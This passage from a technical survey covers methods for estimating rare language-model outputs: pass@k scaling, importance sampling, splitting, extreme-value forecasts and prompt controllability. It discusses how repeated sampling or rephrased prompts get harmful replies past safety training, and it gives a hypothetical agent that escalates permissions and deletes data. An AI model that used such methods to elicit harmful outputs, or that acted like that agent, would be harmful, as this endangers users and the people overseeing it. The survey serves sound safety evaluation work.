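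When the researchers plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had similar curves. The curves differed mainly by a horizontal shift, so using a better model in the family had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor, which can be expressed as a fixed number of bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. This held over the four orders of magnitude they measured, with models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

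### Why the average improves so slowly

Brown and colleagues also found that many of the curves followed a power law, with −log(pass@k) close to a constant times k^−b. When pass@k is close to one, −log(pass@k) nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so this share shrinks in proportion to k^−b. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve it.

For a single problem, the formula at the start of this section predicts that the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts k, much faster than a power law. With p = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts, 0.004% after 1,000 and 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after 10,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had tried repeatedly to get past the safety training of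 leading models. Failure fell exponentially on each problem and each request, although the averages across them mostly followed power laws.

The explanation lies in how p varies between problems. Let f(p) be the density of problems with success probability p. The average share still unsolved after k attempts is

unsolved(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, (1 − p)ᵏ is almost zero except where p is small, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there. Then replace (1 − p)ᵏ by e^−pk and substitute z = pk, a short route that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also takes:

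unsolved(k) ≈ C × k^−b × ∫ z^(b−1) e^−z dz, for z from 0 to ∞

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k, so the unsolved share is C × Γ(b) × k^−b, a power law with exponent b.

A rougher argument gives the same exponent. After k attempts, most problems with p well above 1/k are solved and most with p well below 1/k are not. The unsolved share is therefore about the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), that share is proportional to k^−b. The chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially once k passes 1/p, but the unsolved share falls more slowly because there are always harder problems with p below 1/k.

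Even a benchmark that is easy on average behaves like this. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one attempt at each problem solves half of them on average. The density near zero is constant, so b is 1, and the expected unsolved share after k attempts at each problem is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 10,000 attempts, that share is 0.01%, while a single problem with p = 1% has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of remaining unsolved.

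Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, an average that follows a power law in the long run requires a density of this shape near zero. This explains an exception in the data on harmful requests. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B complied faster than any power law would predict. All 159 requests succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no extremely difficult ones to slow the average down. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds the same dependence in a simplified, exactly solvable linear model. In that model, with a perfect verifier and negligible error from limited training, the exponent depends only on how common the very hard cases are.

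A power law also means that the more attempts have failed on a problem, the less likely the next one is to succeed. If b is 0.3, doubling the number of attempts leaves 2^−0.3, or 81%, of the unsolved problems unsolved. A problem that has resisted 10,000 attempts therefore has only a 19% chance of being solved in the next 10,000, compared with the 63% expected if p is assumed to be about one in 10,000.

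### Predicting larger budgets from smaller ones

The usual way to predict pass@k for a huge number of samples from a small test is to plot pass@k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it, which assumes that the power law continues. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this often works badly, sometimes predicting that models would solve more than 100% of the problems. One reason is that the points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they are not independent. Another is that the line may describe only the easier problems.

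For example, suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1. The first term dominates up to ten attempts, so the curve looks like a power law with an exponent near 1. A line through the values at one and ten attempts, drawn on log-log axes, predicts that about one problem in 700,000 will remain unsolved after a million attempts. The true share is about one in 400, because the second term shrinks only about fourfold over those million attempts.

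Kazdan and colleagues therefore estimate how p varies across problems, and then calculate pass@k from that. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each problem. They also take most of their samples from the problems with the fewest successes so far, since the easy ones have little effect at large k. On programming, mathematics and harmful-request data, their predictions were closer than those of the older methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. They could not test the method on success rates below about one in 10,000 (13 bits).

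Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a test with n samples per problem generally can't determine pass@k for k above n without further assumptions, whatever fitting method is used. Such a test records how many problems had no success, one success and so on. These counts determine pass@k for every k up to n, but generally not beyond it, even with infinitely many problems. For example, problems with a success rate of one in a thousand and problems with a rate of one in a million will both almost always produce zero successes in 16 samples. After 1,000 samples per problem, the model will have solved about 63% of the problems with the higher rate and about 0.1% of those with the lower rate. Testing more problems makes the counts more precise, but distinguishing these cases requires more samples per problem.

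In one of their examples, two sets of problems give exactly the same counts at 64 samples each, yet the unsolved share falls as a power law in one set and eventually exponentially in the other. They also measured the ambiguity in Brown and colleagues' data. They calculated what counts a 16-sample test would give on average, and worked out every unsolved share at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with them:

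| Model and task | Unsolved at 1,000 attempts | Range consistent with 16 samples | Range consistent with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming contests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 64 samples the ranges are narrow, so some extrapolation is possible. But they are calculated as if the counts were known perfectly, and a real test on 100 or so problems would add considerable sampling error. Assuming a beta distribution does not reliably make extrapolation accurate. On school mathematics, Singh and Singh's beta fit predicted an unsolved share at least 85 times too low, because nearly all the remaining failures came from a single problem with a success rate of about one in 800. On the other three data sets the fit was too pessimistic, by 4.5% to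 29% relative to the top of the plausible range.

Developers can also use pass@k to predict how larger models will perform. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) treats extra attempts as a hint of strength log₂ k, so doubling the number of attempts adds one unit of strength. A single formula fitted to both model size and hint strength generally predicted larger models' single-attempt accuracy better than the baseline, but worse than the paper's main method, which combines several predictions.

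All these forecasts assume separate attempts, none of which uses information from earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where a model revises its answer after seeing an error message, or where an attacker adapts each request to the last refusal. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether success on short attempts predicts what a model can do with one much longer attempt.

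Extrapolation is even riskier for a particular output. A power law describes an average over many problems, but assessing the risk of one weapon design requires the p of that design. Among the 140 programming problems in Singh and Singh's analysis, 87 had no correct solution in 10,000 samples. Some may have a success rate of one in 20,000, so another day of sampling would solve them. Others may have a rate of 10⁻⁵⁰. Both kinds have failed 10,000 times so far, so these results don't show which problems are which.

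## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, its chance of success on each attempt is probably below 3 in 10,000. More failures lower this limit but never bring it to zero. Several newer methods estimate small probabilities with far fewer samples, but researchers have confirmed their accuracy mainly on small models and simple events.

### What a run of failures proves

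An event with a probability of 3/n has about a 95% chance of appearing within n samples. If an event has not appeared in n samples, statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on its probability with 95% confidence, a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not appeared in 10,000 samples, its surprisal is probably at least 12 bits, and after a billion samples it is probably at least 28. The samples put no upper limit on the surprisal, because an impossible event would also never appear.

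The limit still leaves room for a lot of harm. The experiment in which Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B also covered four other models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
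| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful reply to 257 of the requests. For each of these, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the probability of a harmful reply. At that limit, a service that received a million such requests a day would produce about 300 harmful replies a day. Small tests can also rank models wrongly. With fewer than about 1,000 replies per request, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to more of the requests than Llama-3.1-8B did, but with more replies the order reversed.

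Even a handful of successes gives only a rough estimate of the probability. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 successes. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, that requires about 10¹¹ samples.

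### Unusual prompts and unlucky draws

An output can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because the model seldom produces it even when the prompt allows it. Across all the requests a service receives,

P(event) = sum over all prompts x of share(x) × p(x)

where share(x) is the fraction of requests that consist of the prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that the reply to x has the property.

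Suppose two chatbots each produce a harmful output on one request in a million. Chatbot A has the same one-in-a-million chance on every prompt. Chatbot B produces the output every time, but only on one prompt in a million. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a 63% chance of seeing the output from chatbot A and a 0.1% chance of seeing it from chatbot B. If the tester instead tries a million different prompts once each, the chance is 63% for both.

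Testers can cover more prompts by imitating real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2026 with a deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it will receive after release. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), the simulation loses resolution once an event is rare enough. Any method that only counts events has this problem, because the rule of three applies however realistic the prompts are.

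### Sampling from a modified copy

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of a given text in a single pass. What makes a rare event hard to measure is finding the texts that belong to it. Importance sampling finds them by drawing from another distribution, q, in which they are common, and then corrects for the difference. For a language model, q is usually a modified copy in which the event is more common. With N samples from the copy,

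estimate = (1/N) × sum of h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) ÷ q(yᵢ)

where h(y) is 1 if the text y has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(y) ÷ q(y) is the weight of the text.

For example, suppose only one text has the property, and its probability is one in a million in the original model and 20% in the copy. In 1,000 samples from the copy, the text appears about 200 times, each time with a weight of 0.000005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.000005 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

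The estimate is correct on average for any copy that can produce every text in the event that the original can produce. How much it varies from run to run depends on the copy. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts, which combine to

relative variance = (1 − r + u) ÷ (N × r)

Here r is the probability of the event in the copy, and u measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of the different texts in the event. If the copy multiplies them all by the same factor, u is zero. When r is one half and u is zero, 100 samples give an error of about 10%. The original probability p doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 samples would also be enough for an event with probability 10⁻⁹, where direct sampling needs 10¹¹.

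No real copy raises the probability of every text in the event by exactly the same factor, and an uneven copy can give misleading estimates. Suppose the event consists of text A, with a probability of one in a million, and text B, with nine in a million. The copy raises A to 20% but B only to one in 100,000. In 99% of runs of 1,000 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about one in a million, ten times too low. In the other 1%, B appears with a weight of 0.9 and the estimate jumps to about 900 in a million, 90 times too high. The estimates average to the true probability over many runs, but almost all of them are close to the same wrong value, which looks plausible.

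Long texts make this worse, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by 20%, in a random direction, the weights of 300-token texts typically vary by a factor of about 30 in either direction. For 3,000 tokens, the factor is more than 50,000. A copy that stays closer to the original has steadier weights but produces the event less often.

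### How accurate the estimates have been

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 replies per request from a modified copy of each model. For most requests, the estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 direct samples. Estimating probabilities near one in 10,000 took as few as 500 samples, while 500 direct samples would miss an event that rare 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

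The check works only down to about one in 10,000, since 10,000 direct samples can't confirm anything much rarer. Some estimates are far lower, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 to one request. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, although an unrestricted softmax gives every harmful reply a nonzero probability.

Yang and colleagues checked their estimates at much lower probabilities using events whose probability they could find another way. One kind of event is a given word appearing in the next 50 tokens. They generated ordinary replies and, for each reply, added up the probabilities the model gave the word at each step until it appeared. The average of these sums equals the probability of the event. Every reply contributes a small positive number even if the word never appears, so the true value is known to within about 1% even at 10⁻⁹.

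The 319 events came from two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The table shows how many samples GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The saving accounts for the computation used to make the copy.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the copy | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
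| One given word, in 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order, in 10 tokens | 0.7% | 455 | 256 | None (146 times the cost) |

Making a copy for a single-word event took 38,400 samples, which is worthwhile only if the event is rare. Three words in any order took more samples than the same words in a fixed order, even though the any-order event is more common, because the copy has to cover every order. Single words in 10-token replies took about four times as many samples with Gemma-2 as with GPT-2.

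With only 128 samples from the copy, the estimates were less accurate. Across 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of 15. That is accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁶, which is sufficient for many decisions about risk. But these events were single words in short texts, and the search for each copy was unusually easy to guide because the model's own probability for the word showed at every step how close the search was to the event.

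In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics that needs no modified copy of the model. They estimated how often an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how hard it is to read. After many rounds, hard-to-read stories are common, and reweighting recovers their original probability. The method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, but it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those samples could.

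The lowest of those estimates are uncertain. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some changed by nearly their whole value, and the researchers claim only that the order of magnitude is probably right. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on their single-word events. It was accurate for moderately rare words but never produced an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵, even with 38% more computing than their own method used. (They were comparing it with a method they had invented, so an independent test would be more convincing.)

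### Splitting a rare event into steps

A rare event is easier to estimate as the last of several events, each contained in the one before. If every text in E₂ is also in E₁, every text in E₃ is also in E₂, and so on up to Eₘ, then

P(Eₘ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₘ | Eₘ₋₁)

An event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be divided into nine steps, each passed by 10% of the samples that passed the one before. If each step takes about 1,000 samples, the whole estimate takes about 9,000, while direct sampling would need three billion for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. The difficulty is drawing samples that have already passed the earlier steps. Splitting methods keep the samples that passed the last step, change them slightly at random, and discard any change that makes a sample fail that step.

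Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest replies, which all ran to at least 878 tokens. From these prompts they built a new set whose replies were all at least that long. The longest 10% of replies in the new set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest 10% in the next set had at least 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate required 3,700 replies. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one reply of that length.

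The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%, from 1,900 replies. In nearly all of its replies that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

Splitting needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models. But these results are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts are strings of 40 tokens that a program picks by mapping random numbers onto the vocabulary of a small model. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates in deployment. For another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of endlessly repetitive text was 5% with one source of random prompts and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in only four cases. The averages agreed,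 but the researchers don't claim the method is accurate for much rarer events.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting at lower probabilities, on models with one, two and four layers. They took up a problem that Wu and Hilton had posed in 2024: if the input is random, how often does a particular token rank first? The distance between that token's score and the highest other score provides the steps, since the event happens when the gap closes. The true values, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, came from running the models on 4.3 billion random inputs. (Even that many inputs contain an event at 10⁻⁹ only about four times, so the rarest true values are themselves uncertain.)

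Importance sampling over inputs often failed here, finding no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returning an estimate of zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal vectors avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It had the smallest or joint smallest overall error when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer the older method because it tends to overestimate.

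### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A service with a billion users will receive prompts more dangerous than any in its developer's tests. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much more dangerous. They measure p(x), the probability of the harmful output, for every prompt in a small test, and convert each one into a score:

score(x) = −ln(−ln p(x))

The score rises with p(x). They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment. The score at that point gives a forecast of the highest p(x) among those n prompts.

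The reason for the straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the largest values tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. This means assuming that the surprisal of the harmful output on the most dangerous of n prompts falls as a power of n.

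Suppose, for illustration, that it halves with every tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Surprisal on the most dangerous prompt | Probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 bits | one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5 bits | 3% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 bits | 18% |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and samples each one once would probably see nothing wrong, yet the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that produces the harmful output 18% of the time. However, the forecast is sensitive to a few prompts. If the surprisal at 1,000 prompts had been 14 bits instead of 10, the forecast would have been 0.9%.

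Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts seeking instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the raw models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts improved with larger tests, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000.

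The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time. A developer using Jones and colleagues' method is therefore less likely to underestimate the risk. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt to refusals. Most of the tests also used quantities that are quick to compute, such as the probability of one fixed sentence, instead of the probability of getting useful instructions.

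Importance sampling can supply that missing probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to every version. Harmless-looking changes in wording often shifted this probability by several orders of magnitude. Estimates from a random 30% of the versions predicted well how likely the rest were to include one whose probability of a harmful reply exceeded a given threshold. This test was easier than making predictions for a real deployment, because a random split puts some version of almost every request in both groups.

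### What these methods need to know in advance

All these methods need a test for the event, and errors in the test limit what they can measure. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimated probability of harm will never fall much below one in 10,000. A test can also measure something other than what its designers intended. The most difficult stories that Dorman and colleagues found were often highly repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Their readability formula counts characters per word, so a very long nonsense word gives a children's story a university-level score.

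Importance sampling and splitting also need a signal that the output is getting closer to the event. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that if nearly all outputs completely lack a property, researchers have to find a substitute that varies more smoothly. The ideal signal would be the probability that the event will happen, given the text so far. Yang and colleagues point out that computing this exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, about 10⁴⁷ for ten GPT-2 tokens. Before the first token, the ideal signal is the very probability researchers are trying to estimate.

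An imperfect signal can be enough to guide the search. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. Every such incident includes a delete command, so a search that favours delete commands will find more incidents, along with many attempts that fail for lack of permission. Those failed attempts only waste samples. Leaving out some of the ways the event can happen is more serious, because the estimate will then usually be too low and the error won't be visible in the samples.

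For dangerous content that a model has learned but refuses to output, a natural signal for guiding a search is how far the model complies with the request. An undiscovered solution may have no such signal. If nobody knows how the desired machine would work, nobody can say which features all working designs share, or tell a nearly correct design from a hopeless one. A search that favours texts resembling existing designs could miss a working design based on a new principle, because such a design might look quite different.

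If that search finds nothing, the rule of three applies only to the samples from the original model. Finding no events in a million samples from a modified copy shows that the event is rare in the copy, but it could be more common in the original. If 100,000 of the million samples came from the original instead, the event's probability there is probably below 3 in 100,000, the same limit those samples would give without the copy.

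A single success would prove more, because the probability of the event is at least the exact probability of the successful text in the original model. For a 300-token design with one bit of surprisal per token, though, that lower limit is only about 10⁻⁹⁰. A researcher who had found one such design this way, and had also seen 10,000 direct samples fail, could say with confidence only that the probability of getting a working design is between 10⁻⁹⁰ and 3 in 10,000.

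## How a prompt can make an unlikely output likely

An output's probability can change greatly with the prompt. A model will almost never answer a question about the weather with a recipe for onion soup, but it will almost always give the recipe if the user asks for it.

A user can make almost any text likely by pasting it in and asking the model to repeat it, but only if they already have the text. The important question is how far a prompt can raise the probability of an output it doesn't contain. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft, has definitions for studying this.

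### The reachable set

In control theory, a system starts in some state and an operator supplies inputs to steer it. The reachable set is the set of all outputs that some permitted input can produce. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this idea to language models. The state x₀ is a piece of text that the operator can't change. The input u is a string of tokens that the operator places in front of it, and the output y is what the model writes next. They assumed greedy decoding, so each input leads to exactly one output. If the input can have at most k tokens, the reachable set is

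Rᵏ(x₀) = all y for which some u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x₀ with y

For example, let x₀ be "The capital of France is". With nothing before it, a model will probably continue with "Paris". If putting "In my novel, France is ruled from Rome." before x₀ changes the continuation to "Rome", then "Rome" is in the reachable set for any k large enough to fit that sentence.

Nobody can list a whole reachable set. Falcon-7b, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues therefore measure how often a target lies outside the set. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of pairs (x₀, y) if, for a pair drawn at random,

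P(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

If k is 10 and ε is 0.03, for instance, inputs of up to ten tokens can produce at least 97% of the targets.

One study tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on passages from Wikipedia. Each target was a single token, and a program searched for an input that would make that token the model's most likely output.

| Target token | Share reached with at most ten input tokens |
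|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | At least 97% on all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought most likely | At least 85% on all three models |
| A token from a random place in the model's ranking | 46% on Falcon-7b |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four input tokens or fewer. Among the randomly chosen targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the input had to be. A low probability under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a token will stay unlikely under another.

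These percentages are minimums, because the search may have missed inputs that work. But they apply only to single tokens on early models. A design of 300 tokens needs one prompt that steers all 300, and finding a separate input for each token doesn't show that such a prompt exists. A token can also rank first without being likely. In a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the top token could in theory have a probability of only about 0.002%, and greedy decoding would still select it every time.

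Finding the right prompt can be very difficult. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a model will give a particular answer to any prompt whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that answer. This holds even for a single question and greedy decoding. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly by running the model, but nobody knows a method that quickly determines in every case whether a working prompt exists, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof uses models specially constructed to encode hard logic puzzles, so searches on ordinary models may well succeed. However, a developer who wants to prove that no prompt leads to a dangerous output can't rely on a fast general procedure.

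Longer prompts don't always give more control. According to Yu and colleagues, if a prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer, taken from the prompt, to every question with the same length and last token.

### What the theorem on attention rules out

A search can show that an output is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem that rules out some outputs, but only for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer where tokens exchange information. This layer replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, so the result is the sum of a part that comes from the input u and a part from the fixed text x₀.

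Suppose the operator wants the layer to produce a particular vector. The part from x₀ may point partly sideways, at right angles to the desired vector, and the input has to cancel this sideways component exactly. Each input token can contribute only a limited amount, because the token vectors have limited length and the layer's weights can stretch them only so far. No input of k tokens or fewer can produce the desired vector if, at any position,

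d > k × γ

Here d is the length of the sideways component when the layer receives x₀ alone, and γ is a limit on what each input token can contribute. If d is 5 and γ is 2, for example, one or two tokens can't produce the vector. With three or more tokens, the theorem doesn't rule it out, but it may still be unreachable.

The theorem only rules out exact vectors inside one layer. A real model has many layers with other operations between them, and many different final vectors lead to the same token. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to complete transformer blocks as an open problem, so we can't yet use it to prove that a model will never write a given text.

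*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether networks are surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the paper can examine a network's building blocks one at a time. Some weight settings prevent surjectivity. For example, an attention layer whose value weights are all zero outputs only zeros. Even if a network is surjective, users who type text can't reach all its outputs, because there are only countably many possible texts but uncountably many possible output vectors. Almost all of these vectors need an input that no text provides.

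### What ordinary requests can reach

The program that Bhargava and colleagues used could try any string of tokens, however odd. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead measured what users can get with ordinary requests. In their setup, the starting state is the opening of a conversation, the inputs are the user's messages, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1.

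Their method divides the scale into N bins, draws m requests at random from a distribution the tester chooses, and records which bins the replies fall into. By the formula for repeated misses, the chance of missing at least one bin with probability p or more is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, the tester needs

m ≥ ln(δ/N) ÷ ln(1 − p)

requests, and at least N. With ten bins and both p and δ at 5%, 104 requests are enough. The tester can then be 95% confident that every bin with a probability of 5% or more has appeared. The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works.

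Cheng and colleagues find values that are reachable from nearly any opening by repeating the test from many openings and keeping only the bins that appear every time. If fewer than 90% of openings can reach a bin, the chance that 57 random openings all reach it is less than 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%. Finding bins that are reachable from a share 1 − α of openings requires at least ln(ε × δ) ÷ ln(1 − α) openings, where ε limits the total weight of bins that are wrongly kept and δ is the chance of exceeding that limit. With α at 10% and both ε and δ at 5%, this gives 57. Errors in the separate tests reduce the overall confidence, so each test has to be more accurate than the final result.

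In one experiment, the user asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a certain level of formality, and after each reply told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal. With a plain request, none of the models could reach the whole formality scale within five turns from at least 90% of openings. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

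A model can also cover the whole scale without giving users the value they ask for. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models reached more of the scale, but the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values chosen at random. Feedback often made models overshoot the target. Gemma3-4B did much better on other tasks, such as producing an even or odd number. When asked for up to 20 objects, the best image generator typically missed the count by about 3.5.

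Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are rarely controllable even on simple tasks. This doesn't contradict Bhargava and colleagues, because a suitable prompt can exist even if most ordinary requests fail. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce the formality values they requested. Their guarantees apply only to the distribution of requests, the openings and the measurement they chose.

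Poor control is not evidence of safety, because a model that can't reliably write a moderately formal story may still write something dangerous in response to one unusual prompt. The method would have trouble finding that prompt, since it doesn't cover bins with a probability below p. Even with only two bins, safe and unsafe, it would need about 3.7 billion requests to cover events with a probability of one in a billion.

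### Reaching a meaning almost surely

A prompt that leads to an output nearly every time is much more useful than one that leads to it once in a trillion attempts. Soatto and colleagues found that a model can reach any meaning with some small probability, but they set a stronger condition for calling a model controllable. For every meaningful sentence, some starting prompt must lead to it with a probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps. When the target is a meaning instead of a specific sentence, any sentence with that meaning counts.

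They conclude that chatbots are controllable in this stronger sense, as long as the prompts and replies are meaningful. They call a text meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. The conclusion depends on the assumption that, in a well-trained model, prompt meanings and reply meanings correspond almost one to one, so with high probability someone can work backwards from any reply to a prompt that produces it.

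This postulate assumes much of what the conclusion asserts. Soatto and colleagues call it "the most fragile element" of their analysis, and say that testing it would take infeasibly large experiments. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also calls their assumptions strong. Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful text leaves out gibberish prompts, for which Soatto and colleagues make no prediction.

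Even if the postulate is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the prompt. If some prompt makes a model write a working design for a machine no one has invented, finding that prompt may be as hard as inventing the machine.

### How evidence in the prompt adds up

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of how short prompts can change probabilities by many orders of magnitude. The text that models learn from has many kinds of author, some polite and some abusive. A model may therefore behave as if it first picked a kind of author and then wrote as that author would. With two kinds, one rare and one common, the probability of a text is a mixture:

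P(text) = a × rare(text) + (1 − a) × common(text)

The weight a is the share of the rare component before any prompt. A prompt s is evidence about which component is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the prompt are the odds before it multiplied by how much better the rare component predicts the prompt:

odds(rare : common) = a ÷ (1 − a) × rare(s) ÷ common(s)

Suppose each sentence of the prompt is eᵇ times as likely under the rare component as under the common one. The sentence then favours the rare component by b nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After n such sentences, and with a very small,

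odds ≈ a × e^(bn)

The odds are even when n = ln(1/a) ÷ b. If a is one in a billion and b is 1, this is 20.7, so 21 sentences are enough:

| Sentences in the prompt | Share of the rare component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 21 | 57% |
| 25 | 98.6% |

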